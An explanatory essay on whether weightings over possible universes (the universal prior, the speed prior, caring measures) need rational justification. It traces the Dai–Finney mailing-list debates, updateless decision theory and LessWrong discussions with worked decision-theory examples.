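# Do preferences over universes and subjective priors need a rational justification?

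## Weighting universes: the question and the concepts it needs

In January 2002, two members of the Everything List, a mailing list for people who discuss the idea that all possible universes exist, disagreed about how an agent should weigh those universes. Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: my current position*, asked Wei Dai why anyone should care more or less about universes that are slow to compute. The question treats a universe as something a computer program could produce step by step, with some universes taking vastly more steps than others. Dai held that the weights are an arbitrary matter of preference, while Finney thought that reason and observation ought to settle them.

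The same issue comes up outside cosmology. A doctor reading a test result and a physicist comparing two theories also start from weights that the evidence in front of them did not supply. If nobody needs a reason for the weights they put on universes, it is not obvious why the doctor should need one for hers.

Finney was replying to a case in which someone wants to crack a bank's encryption key, which is worth $4 million to them. They can build a quantum computer for $2 million or a classical computer for $3 million. The classical computer works in every universe, but the quantum computer works only in universes that are slow to compute, because, as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs an enormous number of steps to simulate a large quantum computer. Which machine to build therefore depends on how much weight the slow universes get.

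### Utilities, weights and expected utility

Decision theory handles such choices with two sets of numbers. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent starts from, before any of the evidence in question. To score an act, the agent multiplies the utility of what the act leads to in each possible situation by the weight of that situation, and adds up the products:

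expected utility of an act = sum over situations of (weight × utility)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Without the umbrella, getting wet is worth 0 and staying dry is worth 10. Taking it therefore has an expected utility of 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the probability of rain were below one half, the walker should leave it, even with the same tastes.

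The bank key example works the same way. Let a million dollars count as one unit of utility, and let *w* be the weight of the slow universes. The quantum computer nets 2 in the slow universes, where it works, and loses 2 in the others, where it fails, so its weighted utility is 2*w* − 2(1 − *w*), or 4*w* − 2. The classical computer nets 1 everywhere. The quantum computer is therefore the better buy exactly when *w* is above three quarters.

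This arithmetic is the same whatever *w* expresses. It could be how strongly the agent believes that quantum computers work, or how much the agent cares about the places where they do. This report uses the neutral word "weighting" for the numbers by which an agent multiplies the value of what happens in each universe when it decides.

### Bayes' rule and where it starts

Finney proposed to find the right weights by experiment: build a small quantum computer and see whether it works. The standard way to learn from such a test is Bayes' rule, which for a hypothesis H and evidence E reads

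P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the procedure into two steps. The agent first sets the weight of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the remaining weights by a common factor so that they sum to one again.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the small machine works nine times in ten in slow universes, and that experimenters in fast universes get a spurious success one time in twenty. One agent starts with equal weights on slow and fast universes, while another starts with a weight of 1 in 100 on slow ones. Both then see the machine appear to work.

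| Universe and result | Even start, before | Even start, after | 1-in-100 start, before | 1-in-100 start, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, machine works | 0.450 | 0.947 | 0.0090 | 0.154 |
| Slow, machine fails | 0.050 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| Fast, machine seems to work | 0.025 | 0.053 | 0.0495 | 0.846 |
| Fast, machine fails | 0.475 | 0 | 0.9405 | 0 |

The experiment multiplied each agent's odds on the slow universes by the same factor, 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. The first agent's odds rose from 1:1 to 18:1, and the second's from 1:99 to about 2:11. When the bank key comes up, the first agent's probability is above the threshold of three quarters, so it builds the quantum computer, while the second builds the classical one. Both saw the same result and applied the rule correctly.

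The rule turns old weights into new ones, so an agent needs weights before it can apply the rule. If it got its even odds from an earlier experiment, it must have gone into that experiment with a prior. The two core Bayesian norms (have credences that obey the probability axioms, and revise them as above) do not guarantee that people will learn from experience in the usual direction. After a hundred black ravens and no others, the next raven can be more or less likely to be black than before, depending on which coherent prior the agent started with. The problem of the priors is the question of what else, if anything, should govern the starting weights.

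In a later post, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai wrote that appealing to biology only moves the regress back a step. Evolution presumably built some useful expectations into our genes, and we can trust them to the extent that evolution worked like Bayesian learning, but then we have to account for the "prior of evolution".

### One real universe, or many

So far it has made no difference how many universes are real. In the usual setting, exactly one is real, and the weights express the agent's uncertainty about which one. In the other setting, many universes are real, the agent or something exactly like it exists in some of them, and a single decision affects all of those.

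A simplified case from *relevance of the real measure* (Dai 2001) shows the difference. Universes A and B have the same history up to an experiment, which comes out one way in A and the other way in B. A has weight 0.9 and B has weight 0.1. Before the experiment, somebody offers an even-odds bet that pays $10 in A and loses $10 in B. The weighted sum is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the standard advice is to accept. If only one universe is real, the $8 is an average over what might happen to one gambler. But if both are real, one gambler will certainly gain $10 and another will certainly lose $10, and it is no longer clear what the 0.9 represents.

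*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists four possible answers to that question. First, the weights may be beliefs about which world is real, which is the ordinary reading. Second, all the worlds may be real, with the weights as beliefs about which of them one is in. A belief about where, when or which copy one is is called a self-locating credence. Third, worlds may differ in how real they are, in which case the weighting is an objective feature of the set of universes, called a "measure". Fourth, all the worlds may be real, with the weights as how much the agent cares about each, called a caring measure. Dai found something arbitrary in all four, because the starting weights should represent complete ignorance, yet anyone who inspected them could get some information from them.

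In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) gave an argument from economy for taking the many-universe setting seriously. He assumed that every possible universe is computable, and pointed out that a program which runs all of them can be very short. It lists every program, runs the first on every second step, runs the next on every second step of those left over, and so on, so that it eventually computes each moment of each universe. A program for just one universe full of truly random noise has to be long, because no short program can generate that noise. (Noise that merely looks random to the inhabitants may come from a short program.) The saving is in program length, not running time, and Schmidhuber presented it as a point in favour of simple explanations, which falls short of evidence.

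The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, went further, postulating that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. His theory has no free parameters, and he argued that it is testable because it yields probability distributions for the outcomes of experiments. Physicists who follow Hugh Everett instead start from quantum mechanics. On his reading, every outcome that the theory allows happens in some branch of the world.

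Someone who accepts that there are many universes still needs starting weights for them. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber applied Bayes' rule to the question "In which universe am I?", with the observer's own existence as the evidence. This evidence rules out the universes that do not contain the observer, and the probability of being in each of the others remains proportional to its prior. If three universes have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the observer exists only in the last two, their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. Because the result depends on the prior in this way, Schmidhuber treated each choice of prior as a "theory of everything" in its own right.

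### Programs, machines and the universal prior

Any such prior needs a way to list the universes. The participants in the debate mostly wrote a universe's history as a string of 0s and 1s and asked which programs print it. A program is also a finite string of 0s and 1s, which a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, reads from an input tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can run any program. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a machine as universal if, for every Turing machine T, there is some prefix that, when placed in front of any input, makes the universal machine produce what T would have produced from that input.

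Ray Solomonoff used such machines in the 1960s to define a prior for any string whatever. Choose a universal machine U and fill its input tape by tossing a fair coin, heads for 1 and tails for 0. The universal prior of a string *x*, which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines in just this way, is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*. A particular program *p* of length ℓ(*p*) comes up by chance with probability 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), so

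M(*x*) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) over the programs *p* whose output on U begins with *x*.

If only two programs did this, one of 3 bits and one of 5, then M(*x*) would be 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32, and the shorter program would contribute four fifths of it. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution. A universe with brief laws and a simple beginning therefore gets far more weight than one whose history has no short description.

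The sum must include only minimal programs, meaning the input the machine has read when it writes the last bit of *x*. Otherwise the program 010 would be counted again as 0100 and 0101, each with an extra digit that the machine never read. The weights are also not quite an ordinary probability distribution. Some programs print *x* and then nothing more, so the weights of *x* followed by 0 and *x* followed by 1 add up to less than the weight of *x*.

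A more serious complication is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still fixes one universal machine as the reference in its definition. Choosing another would change every string's prior by at most a constant factor, because a translator of fixed length converts programs for one machine into programs for the other. Schmidhuber concluded in 1997 that the choice of machine is not important. But a translator of 100 bits allows priors to differ by a factor of 2^100, about 10^30, which matters a great deal to an agent that must decide with little evidence. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objected that there are infinitely many universal machines, and hence infinitely many universal priors, and that we do not even know what a justification for preferring one would look like.

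Unlike the universal prior, which doesn't depend on how long a program runs, Schmidhuber's speed prior gives less weight to whatever is slow to compute.

### What it would be to ground a weighting

People who ask whether a weighting has a rational grounding can have quite different demands in mind.

People who ask for a rational justification may want consistency, which requires that the weights obey the probability axioms and that the agent's preferences not conflict with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which values and beliefs are reasonable. An agent can meet this standard whether it gives the slow universes a weight of 0.01 or 0.99.

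People who ask for a rational justification may want a reason that binds anyone who understands it, whatever that person likes. One candidate is the rule that an agent should weight all possibilities equally unless it has a reason not to.

Or they may want the weighting to agree with a fact. It would then be right or wrong, as a thermometer reading is, even if no one could check it.

An agent can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. It could be consistent and still be badly wrong about the true measure of the universes, if there is one. A true measure could exist without anyone ever finding an argument for it. A rule such as spreading weight evenly could bind everyone even if there were no true measure for the resulting weights to match.

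People have taken four positions on these demands. Dai holds that the weights are preferences and need no more justification than preferring abstract to representational art. Finney and Schmidhuber, in different ways, took the weighting to be a fact about the universes, which agents should try to match in their own weights. Subjective Bayesians treat the weights as beliefs and permit any that are coherent. Others, including objective Bayesians, hold that reason also rules out some coherent priors, perhaps all but one.

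## The view that the weighting is a preference and needs no justification

Dai came to this view in December 2001, while he and Schmidhuber were arguing about which measure over universes was real. He began to wonder what difference the answer would make to anyone's decisions.

His test case was the $10 bet on universe A, with measure 0.9, against universe B, with measure 0.1. Dai pointed out that the standard value of the bet, $8, already assumes that the bettor cares about universes in proportion to their measure. Someone who cares only about B values the bet at −$10. If a bettor gives A a weight of *a* and B a weight of *b*, the bet is worth 10*a* − 10*b*, so they should accept when *a* is larger than *b*. Dai concluded that a measure affects decisions only if the utility function includes it, and he could not see why it must.

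Dai then considered the extreme case, in which A has measure 1 and B has measure 0, so that only A is real. B still exists in the way that mathematical objects do, and he thought a person could rationally refuse the bet out of concern for what happens in B.

Dai thought it was circular to reply that most people behave roughly as if they used the real measure, because "most" already counts people by measure. If B is full of people who ignore the measure and care only about B, anyone who counts only B will find that most people ignore the measure.

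Finney objected that measure determines what we can expect to experience, and that in a single universe, a person who bets on an unlikely outcome because it is the only one he cares about will do badly. Dai agreed about the single universe, where evolution would remove such people. But with many universes, a person who cares about A prospers in A and does poorly in B, and the reverse is true of a person who cares about B. Neither can point to the other's failure without first choosing which universe to look at. Dai also thought that utility should depend on what happens in the world rather than on experience, since otherwise everyone's best plan would be to re-run simulations of their favourite experiences. People already care about effects they will never see, as when they write wills and set up foundations.

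So he proposed to keep the claim that all possible universes exist and to drop the objective measure. Each agent's weighting then represents how much that agent cares about each universe. Agents can still use a theory of everything to work out how to act given the weighting they have adopted. For example, under such a theory, someone who adopts the speed prior should act as if large quantum computers were impossible.

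The argument from symmetry is good if A and B are both real, but much weaker if B has measure 0. If bare mathematical existence is enough for a universe to count, the doctor could ignore the test result because she cares more about patients in a universe where the test misleads, and nothing in Dai's argument would show that she is irrational. Someone who finds that incredible can still accept the argument for real universes.

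### The bank key and the taste in art

The bank key example followed in January 2002. As Hal Finney quoted him, Dai described the purchase in two ways. In the first, someone who thinks the speed prior is the correct measure expects the quantum computer to fail and buys the classical one, while someone who thinks the universal prior is correct expects both machines to work and buys the quantum computer because it is cheaper. In the second, both kinds of universe exist, the decision affects both, and a person who adopts the speed prior just doesn't care very much about the slow ones.

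Either way, the quantum computer is the better buy only if *w*, the weight of the slow universes, exceeds 0.75. The two descriptions differ in the attitude they attribute to a person who buys the classical machine. On the first, she doubts that the quantum computer would work. On the second, she is sure that it would work for some of the people making this same purchase and fail for others, and she gives more weight to those for whom it would fail.

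When Finney asked what could make anyone care more or less about slow universes, Dai answered that he cared about them as much as about fast ones, but that the choice was arbitrary. A person who lives both in a simulation and in a "real" world might decide to care less about the simulation. Dai thought she would need no more justification for this than for preferring abstract art to representational art.

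In Dai's comparison, someone who prefers Mondrian to Vermeer has made no mistake about either painter. There may be an explanation of how she acquired that taste, but the explanation is not a justification, and she doesn't need one to act on the taste. Still, the example is convenient for Dai, because a taste in pictures rarely harms other people. A weighting over universes determines how much different people's losses count, so it is closer to favouring one group of people over another, which we usually expect people to justify.

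Finney also asked what an experiment could teach someone who thinks this way. If she finds that quantum computers don't work, he asked, has she decided to care about a certain kind of universe? Dai answered that observation doesn't change what she cares about, only which universes she can still affect.

In the bank key example, suppose a buyer gives the slow and the fast universes a weight of one half each, and can first run a free, perfectly reliable test on a small quantum computer. Without the test, the classical machine is worth 1 (in millions of dollars) and the quantum machine is worth 4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0, so she buys the classical one. With the test, she can plan to build the quantum computer if the small one works and the classical one if it doesn't. This plan nets 2 in the slow universes and 1 in the fast ones, for a weighted average of 1.5. The test is worth half a million dollars to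 her because it lets her act differently in different universes. If the small machine fails, she knows that nothing she does from then on can affect the slow universes, so she can leave them out of her calculations. Her counterpart in a slow universe sees the machine work and leaves out the fast ones.

For any *w* below 0.75, the same calculation makes the test worth *w* million dollars. Someone who adopts the speed prior and gives the slow universes a weight of, say, one in a million should pay at most one dollar for it. Dai accepted that such a person would not bother to build even a small quantum computer. If she saw somebody else's machine working, she would go on acting as if quantum computing were impossible. If one person in a thousand in the fast universes hallucinates such a result, the universes where she is hallucinating outweigh the ones where the machine works by about a thousand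 to one.

Someone who *believes* in the speed prior behaves in exactly the same way, and would say that she had probably hallucinated, so this behavior is not a reason to reject the view. Dai himself said that two agents with the same prior do the same things and differ only in how they justify them.

### Alice and Bob

In January 2004 Eric Hawthorne, another member of the list, asked Dai to explain why the choice of measure is subjective. The first difficulty Dai raised was that every universal machine has its own universal prior. He added that anyone who uses a universal prior has to assume that every universe is computable. Allowing for uncomputable universes requires a broader prior, such as one built on a machine with an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do for every program. But there are stronger oracles,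 and nothing indicates how strong an oracle to use.

A clever enough argument might one day settle the question in favour of a single measure, so Dai added a case in which this has happened. Alice and Bob agree that a measure M is objectively correct. Bob still makes decisions with another measure, M′, which gives universe B more weight than universe A, because he cares more about what happens in B. Dai could not see how Alice could convince Bob that he is being irrational.

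Alice can't point to a fact Bob has missed, since he already accepts that M is objectively correct. She can't accuse him of inconsistency either, because M′ can also obey the probability axioms. She might say that "objectively correct" just means "the measure that rational agents decide by". Bob would then take back his agreement about M, and they would still have to work out what could make any measure correct in that sense.

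The example shows that Alice needs a principle connecting the measure to what people should do, in addition to the measure itself. It is less clear that no such principle exists. A principle is also needed to get from a coin's chance of landing heads to the odds at which somebody should bet on it, yet few people conclude that betting odds are a matter of taste. Dai would presumably answer that a gambler who ignores the chances loses his money, whereas Bob does well in the universes he cares about. If so, the example depends on the symmetry argument of 2001 and is only as strong as that argument.

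### Fewer constraints on preference

Dai also argued from the history of decision theory. Finney had remarked that rationality puts some constraints on utility, since preferences should not be circular. Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, agreed, but replied that decision theorists have repeatedly found and removed unnecessary constraints. Under the earliest theories, people should maximise expected money, which makes the millionth dollar worth as much as the first. Later theories allowed utility to be any function of money, even one that falls as money rises. The move from objective to subjective probabilities removed another constraint. When Finney suggested that logic might determine the answer, Dai replied that logic does not determine which axioms to choose.

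They were discussing copies of a person at the time. In Dai's example, someone will soon exist as four copies, A1, A2, B1 and B2, who must each guess the millionth binary digit of pi. A1 and A2 see the correct digit on a screen, B1 and B2 see the wrong one, and none of them knows which copy they are. A correct guess earns A1, B1 or B2 a very pleasant experience, but earns A2 a slightly less pleasant one. The copies must agree on a strategy beforehand. If they all guess the digit they see, A1 and A2 are right, so A1 gets the very pleasant experience and A2 gets the slightly less pleasant one. If they all guess the opposite digit, B1 and B2 are right, and both get the very pleasant experience.

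Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers. Dai took it to imply that each copy should assign a probability of one quarter to being each of the four. Let the better experience have utility *u* and the other *v*. Guessing the digit on the screen is then worth *u*/4 + *v*/4, while guessing its opposite is worth *u*/2. Since *u* is larger than *v*, only the second strategy is rational under the assumption. But Dai saw nothing irrational in wanting one's copies to have varied experiences, just as someone can prefer a television to a stereo and still prefer one of each to two televisions.

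Finney thought that this works for televisions only because they end up in the same house, and that the values of outcomes that cannot interact should simply add up. By the end of the month, Dai had withdrawn his claim that the self-sampling assumption is incorrect, saying he had probably misused the assumption. He did not withdraw the point about constraints, and he still held that knowing what happens in other branches of the multiverse can change what we value in this one.

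Applied to universes, the historical argument would also remove the requirement to weigh them by a correct measure, but it supports that conclusion only modestly. Decision theorists gave up expected money as the standard because it implied that plainly sensible people were irrational, such as a homeowner who pays $1,200 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $100,000, and so loses $200 on average. Bob is not so plainly sensible. Decision theorists also kept the requirements of consistency throughout, as did Dai, who agreed with Finney that someone who prefers one experience to another should not prefer a coin toss between the two to the certainty of the better one.

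### Four readings and updateless decision theory

By December 2009 Dai was more cautious. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compares the four readings of a weighting listed in the previous section and finds fault with each.

If exactly one world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one, it seems arbitrary that this world is the real one. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would also be very lucky to exist. And since we know nothing about how a world comes to be the real one, we have nothing to base the weights on.

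If all worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about which of them one is in, there is no reason before any observation to favour one over another. But the weights cannot all be equal if the worlds form an infinite list, because their sum would be infinite if each weight were positive and zero if each were zero, never one. Dai had made this point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1999, about the idea that one might be equally likely to be any of infinitely many observers.

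If some worlds are more real than others, it again seems arbitrary which ones are, and we know nothing about the process that made them so.

If the weights express how much one cares about each world, they are just as arbitrary, but Dai thought this might matter less because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. This was his first reason for leaning towards the fourth reading. He also acknowledged that human values already pose many hard problems, and that this reading adds another, which may never be solved.

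A commenter complained that the difference between a creationist and an atheist would then be a matter of taste, and that he might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior on which everything turns out well. Someone replied in the same discussion that choosing the initial weights becomes a task for moral philosophy, which already has the task of choosing a utility function. This is rather different from the comparison with art, because moral philosophers do give reasons for and against values.

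Dai's second motive for the fourth reading came from his own decision theory. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he introduced what became known as updateless decision theory in August 2009. An agent that follows it considers every situation it might find itself in, picks the plan that is best by its original weighting, and carries out its part of the plan. It does not revise the weights when it observes something.

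In most situations, this leads to the same actions as Bayes' rule. The agent from the previous section began with even weights and saw the small quantum computer work. The universes in which that happens have weights of 0.45 (slow) and 0.025 (fast). Bayes' rule scales both up by the same factor, which never changes which act is best, so an agent that leaves them at 0.45 and 0.025 will build the same computer. In November 2009 Dai noted that one could describe ordinary reasoning this way too, with beliefs that only get weaker, and asked why human beliefs don't work like that.

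The two methods lead to different choices when what an agent does in one situation affects what it gets in another. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. An agent that sees tails and updates on it finds that paying costs $100 and gains nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent compares whole plans. The plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 and the plan to refuse has an expected value of $0, so the agent pays even after seeing tails.

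This agent's weights are awkward to describe as beliefs, because it still gives heads a weight of one half while looking at a coin that shows tails. Its behaviour is easier to understand if the weight is how much it cares about the world where the coin landed heads, since it is paying $100 here for the sake of $10,000 there. This supports the fourth reading for anyone who agrees that the agent should pay. Others can take the example as a reason to keep updating. Even someone who pays could say that the one half is the belief the agent had before the toss, and that a good plan should use that belief.

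Dai has not been entirely consistent about what this view implies for the choice of weights. In July 2010, in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, he supposed that the universal prior and Bayesian updating are both wrong, and said that this must then be an objective truth, independent of how human minds work. He thought a mind that couldn't see it would be defective. He contrasted this with ethics, where objective truth either does not exist or is much harder to find. But if a prior expresses what an agent cares about, then whether a prior is wrong should be treated like a question in ethics. Dai also asked whether his intuition was correct and how anyone could tell.

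### Caring about simple universes

Someone who calls the weighting a preference still has to describe it, even if it is arbitrary. Most people act as if simple, orderly universes matter far more than chaotic ones, so on this view they have to say that they like simplicity. Scott Garrabrant, writing as Coscott on the website LessWrong, defended this position in an imaginary dialogue in early 2014.

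One speaker describes a simulated world in which creatures have evolved and now face extinction. The world is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a short fixed rule. The other speaker hopes the creatures will survive, and still hopes so after learning that nobody will ever see the result, that the simulation has been cancelled, and even that nobody ever ran it. He cares less when told instead that the rule takes millions of bits to write down. He finds it more beautiful when an interesting world grows out of a simple beginning.

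The first speaker objects that a person who merely cares about simple universes doesn't expect to see simple things. His friend answers that he cares more about the results of his actions in the cases where simple things happen, so he prepares for simple things to happen, and he asks how that differs from expecting them. The first speaker then asks whether it isn't extremely unlikely that they should find themselves in a simple world, and his friend asks by what measure it is unlikely. If there is no measure on the universes, a simple world can't be improbable.

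Garrabrant's speaker can hold this view consistently, but has no explanation for why the world looks orderly and has to say that the question makes no sense. Someone who believes in a measure that favours simple universes can use that measure to explain the order.

Caring more about simple universes can seem unfair to the inhabitants of complicated ones. In the comments on Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), Garrabrant replied that the weighting can also be described as caring equally about every infinite string of 0s and 1s, where each string is an input tape for a universal machine. As with Solomonoff's coin tosses, a short program appears at the start of more tapes than a long one, so simple universes get more weight because more tapes produce them.

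This avoids the problem Dai raised with Bostrom, that weight can't be spread evenly over an infinite list of worlds, because halving the weight at each digit spreads it evenly over infinite tapes. It still involves a choice, since a different universal machine would produce different universes from the same tapes. Garrabrant claimed only that this was the nearest he could get to measuring all worlds equally.

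Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had tried two years earlier to believe in a multiverse without a measure, raised the more damaging objection that a person can make any theory fit normal behaviour by choosing suitable values. Suppose somebody believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. If the universe is large enough to contain every physically possible thing, it contains copies of this person whose solar systems have such a teapot, and he can say that those are the copies he cares about. Kokotajlo also imagined two groups whose different weightings lead them to expect different results from a large particle collider. The experiment could not settle their dispute, because the losing side could say that it had turned out to live in a more complicated world and that it had never made a prediction.

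Garrabrant conceded that there is no objective difference between his weighting and the teapot believer's. He compared his weighting to his view that killing is bad. He said he has no principled proof of that, but from where he stands killing really is bad, and it would still be bad if he changed his mind. The fit between Garrabrant's view and ordinary behaviour is therefore no evidence for the view, as Kokotajlo pointed out.

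Kokotajlo suspected that people who say they value simplicity don't really do so. He thought they would happily go back to valuing every world equally if someone proved that there is an objective measure that favours simple universes. Garrabrant agreed with part of this. He said that each world has only one weight, which may be subjective or objective, and that he would adopt the objective one if it existed. He treats the weighting as a preference only because he thinks there is no objective measure, so a proof that one exists would refute his position. It would not refute Bob's, because Bob already knows the objective measure and decides by another.

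### How much anyone likes simplicity

Benya's own objection was to how *strongly* the universal prior favours simple universes, since Benya doubted that anyone cares about them that much more than about complex ones. Benya still agreed with Garrabrant that the most reasonable hypothesis was a multiverse of all mathematical structures, with no measure on it, and that in such a multiverse it would be right to care more about simple worlds.

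Among all possible worlds, there is one just like ours except that a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that they live in a multiverse without a measure. A program for that world needs extra bits to specify the voice. If it needs 200 extra bits, the universal prior gives that world about 10^60 times less weight than the same world without the voice, so anyone who cares about worlds in proportion to the universal prior can ignore it.

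Benya considered a plan in which, until something as disorderly as the voice occurs, we act as if there may be a real difference between existing and not existing, and put some effort into understanding what that difference could be. After one such event, we would act on the assumption that there is no measure. The plan seemed rather good to Benya, because a world with a single strange event is still nearly as orderly as ours and seems to matter nearly as much. If we cared in proportion to the universal prior, the plan would be silly, because it would postpone the right behaviour to worlds that hardly count.

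The plan makes sense because ignoring a real measure would be much worse than following the plan needlessly. Benya thought it likely, though not certain, that there is no measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of no measure is 0.9, that following the plan needlessly would lose 1 unit of utility, and that ignoring a real measure would lose 50. The expected loss is then 0.9 from following the plan and 5 from ignoring the possibility of a measure. Someone whose caring fell off as steeply as the universal prior would find far less value in postponing the switch.

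Garrabrant suspected that this intuition was a mistake. Within one world, a million copies of the same good thing may be worth less than a million different good things, and people may wrongly apply that judgment to worlds that never interact. Benya replied that this missed the point, because a world with one disorderly event still seems pretty simple, however long its program is.

If Benya is right, people's preferences do not produce the universal prior. That is a problem for anyone who wants to derive the prior from what we value, but it does not affect Dai's claim that the weights are preferences. If anything, Benya's point fits Dai's view, because Dai never held that people should prefer simple universes.

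In a comment on the post, Dai said he thought the universal prior was originally attractive because it is never *too* different from the right prior, whatever that is, provided that the right prior is computable. The universal prior gives any string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that the right prior gives it, roughly 2^(−*k*) if the program for the right prior is *k* bits long. Dai suggested that something similar holds for caring. A human brain contains finite information, so its pattern of concern can depart only so far from a universal prior. An agent that used the universal prior would therefore look fairly reasonable to us, even though it had the wrong values from our point of view.

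The limit is loose, because a brain holds so much information. Also, on the caring view, an agent with the wrong weights cannot rely on evidence to correct them, because it cannot learn what to care about from observation. Dai was therefore wary of saying that we do, or should, care more about simple worlds, and thought the universal prior might be a distraction.

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, doubted that anyone needs to distribute concern over worlds at all. He argued that a person making a decision has only a mental map of events, with estimates of their probability and value. They will do the same thing in every world where they have the same map, so distinguishing between those worlds is pointless. On this account, people expect simple events because evolution built the process by which they update their maps, and eliminated creatures that expected a thing to happen because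 it never had before. Nesov admitted that he relied on his own preference for simple explanations when he chose this one, so although his account explains why we have our weighting, it would be circular as a justification.

Nesov also thought that the weights are subjective in that different agents have different maps, but objective in that each agent's idealised map is a standard the agent tries to meet in its thinking. Somebody could therefore be wrong about their own weighting, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison with art if a taste is whatever one happens to like. Dai similarly wrote that, if the caring interpretation is right at all, progress depends on first working out what it means for people, who have no built-in utility functions, to have certain values, and what it means for some values to be the ones they *should* have.

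## The view that the weighting is a fact to be matched

Finney objected that if a bettor could ignore the measure of universes, measure would have no purpose. A theory that all universes exist needs a rule that connects those universes with what people experience. Finney proposed that if some physical system has the same structure as a person's mental state, the probability that the person will experience what happens to that system is proportional to the system's measure.

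Under this rule, the bettor in the $10 case should assign probability 0.9 to seeing the outcome that occurs in A. If she bets the other way because she cares only about B, she will probably see herself lose. Finney thought that the theory could explain nothing without such a rule. Every possible observation occurs somewhere, so the claim that all universes exist does not alone give anyone a reason to expect one observation over another.

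Finney accepted part of Dai's argument from symmetry, agreeing that people in low-measure worlds may learn to expect low-measure events and do well by it. But he held that each of us is more likely to be in a high-measure world, because that is what measure means.

There are two bettors, one in each universe, and before the experiment neither can tell which one she is. Counting them gives each a probability of one half of being in A. To get 0.9, Finney needs some fact about A that makes a bettor more likely to be there, and calling that fact "measure" doesn't explain what it is.

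Dai was willing to suppose that the rule is true, but he denied that it settles what to do, because he thought utility should not depend on experience. If it did, he warned, everyone would do best to re-run simulations. Finney doubted this. He said that a person absorbed in simulations would be exposed to unexpected threats, and that nobody can rule out in advance that making oneself happy this way is the best course. Dai answered that, if utility depended on experience, the threats would matter only because they would cut the re-running short. He allowed that such a life might be best for someone, but denied that it could be best for everyone. Finney's rule therefore has most force against people who care only about their own future experience, and much less against people who also care about what happens after they die.

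### Measure as a degree of existence

Finney agreed that measure has to be more than a label. If programmers ran two simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants and labeled them with measures of 0.9 and 0.1, changing those numbers would change nothing for the inhabitants. Finney suggested that running the first world nine times as often might work better, since its inhabitants could then plausibly expect to find themselves in that world. But he didn't find this very helpful, because it seemed to him as arbitrary as simply requiring measure to behave like probability.

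Dai replied that the extra runs make no difference from the inside either. He also saw no obvious reason why the inhabitants should care nine times as much about a world just because somebody ran it nine times.

Copies at least give measure a meaning that someone could check by counting. If nine of ten runs are of the first world, a person who spreads her belief evenly over the runs assigns that world a probability of 0.9. But the even spread is an extra assumption, and it fails if there are infinitely many runs.

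Another view is that worlds exist to different degrees, though it is unclear what this could mean for somebody who lives in one. *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, a post on an online forum, describes a simulation whose controller pauses it and computes the billionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, the simulation resumes at its old speed. Otherwise it resumes a trillion times slower. Under the universal prior, which ignores running time, the inhabitants learn nothing about the digit from still existing. If measure instead falls in proportion to running time, they should be almost certain that the digit is even. Yet their lives feel the same at either speed, so anyone who holds that the slower world is a trillion times less real needs to explain what its inhabitants have lost.

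The December 2001 exchange ended with Dai's proposal to drop objective measure. Finney had said that without measure the multiverse yields no predictions. Dai replied that without a decision theory, a prediction is only a number attached to a statement. Finney returned to the subject three weeks later with his question about slow universes.

Dai had asked why he should care about universes in proportion to the speed prior, even if he lived in a multiverse that ran on Schmidhuber's program. Finney answered that we live in the universe and cannot choose whatever reality we like, but this does not explain why Dai should care in those proportions rather than others. Dai, in turn, gave up an explanation he had once used, which depends on there being a measure. In January 1999, in a message that Finney quoted, he had written that a larger measure helps to explain why Finney is Finney and not "some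 bug-eyed alien". He compared this to a card game, where knowing how the cards were dealt no longer helps a player who has seen her hand but does help to explain the hand.

### The fastest way to run everything

Schmidhuber made a more definite proposal about which measure is the real one. His 1997 method gives each program on a list half as many steps as the one before. It computes each universe as quickly as the fastest program for that universe, up to a constant factor. That factor can be enormous, since the thousandth program on the list gets only one step in 2^1000.

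*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a better method, FAST, which Schmidhuber adapted from a search procedure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. FAST works in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every program of at most *i* bits, giving a program of length ℓ 2^(*i* − ℓ) steps. If the programs are listed in order of length, the thousandth is about ten bits long, so it gets roughly one step in a thousand. Each phase repeats the work of the one before but takes about twice as long, so the repetition adds little to the total.

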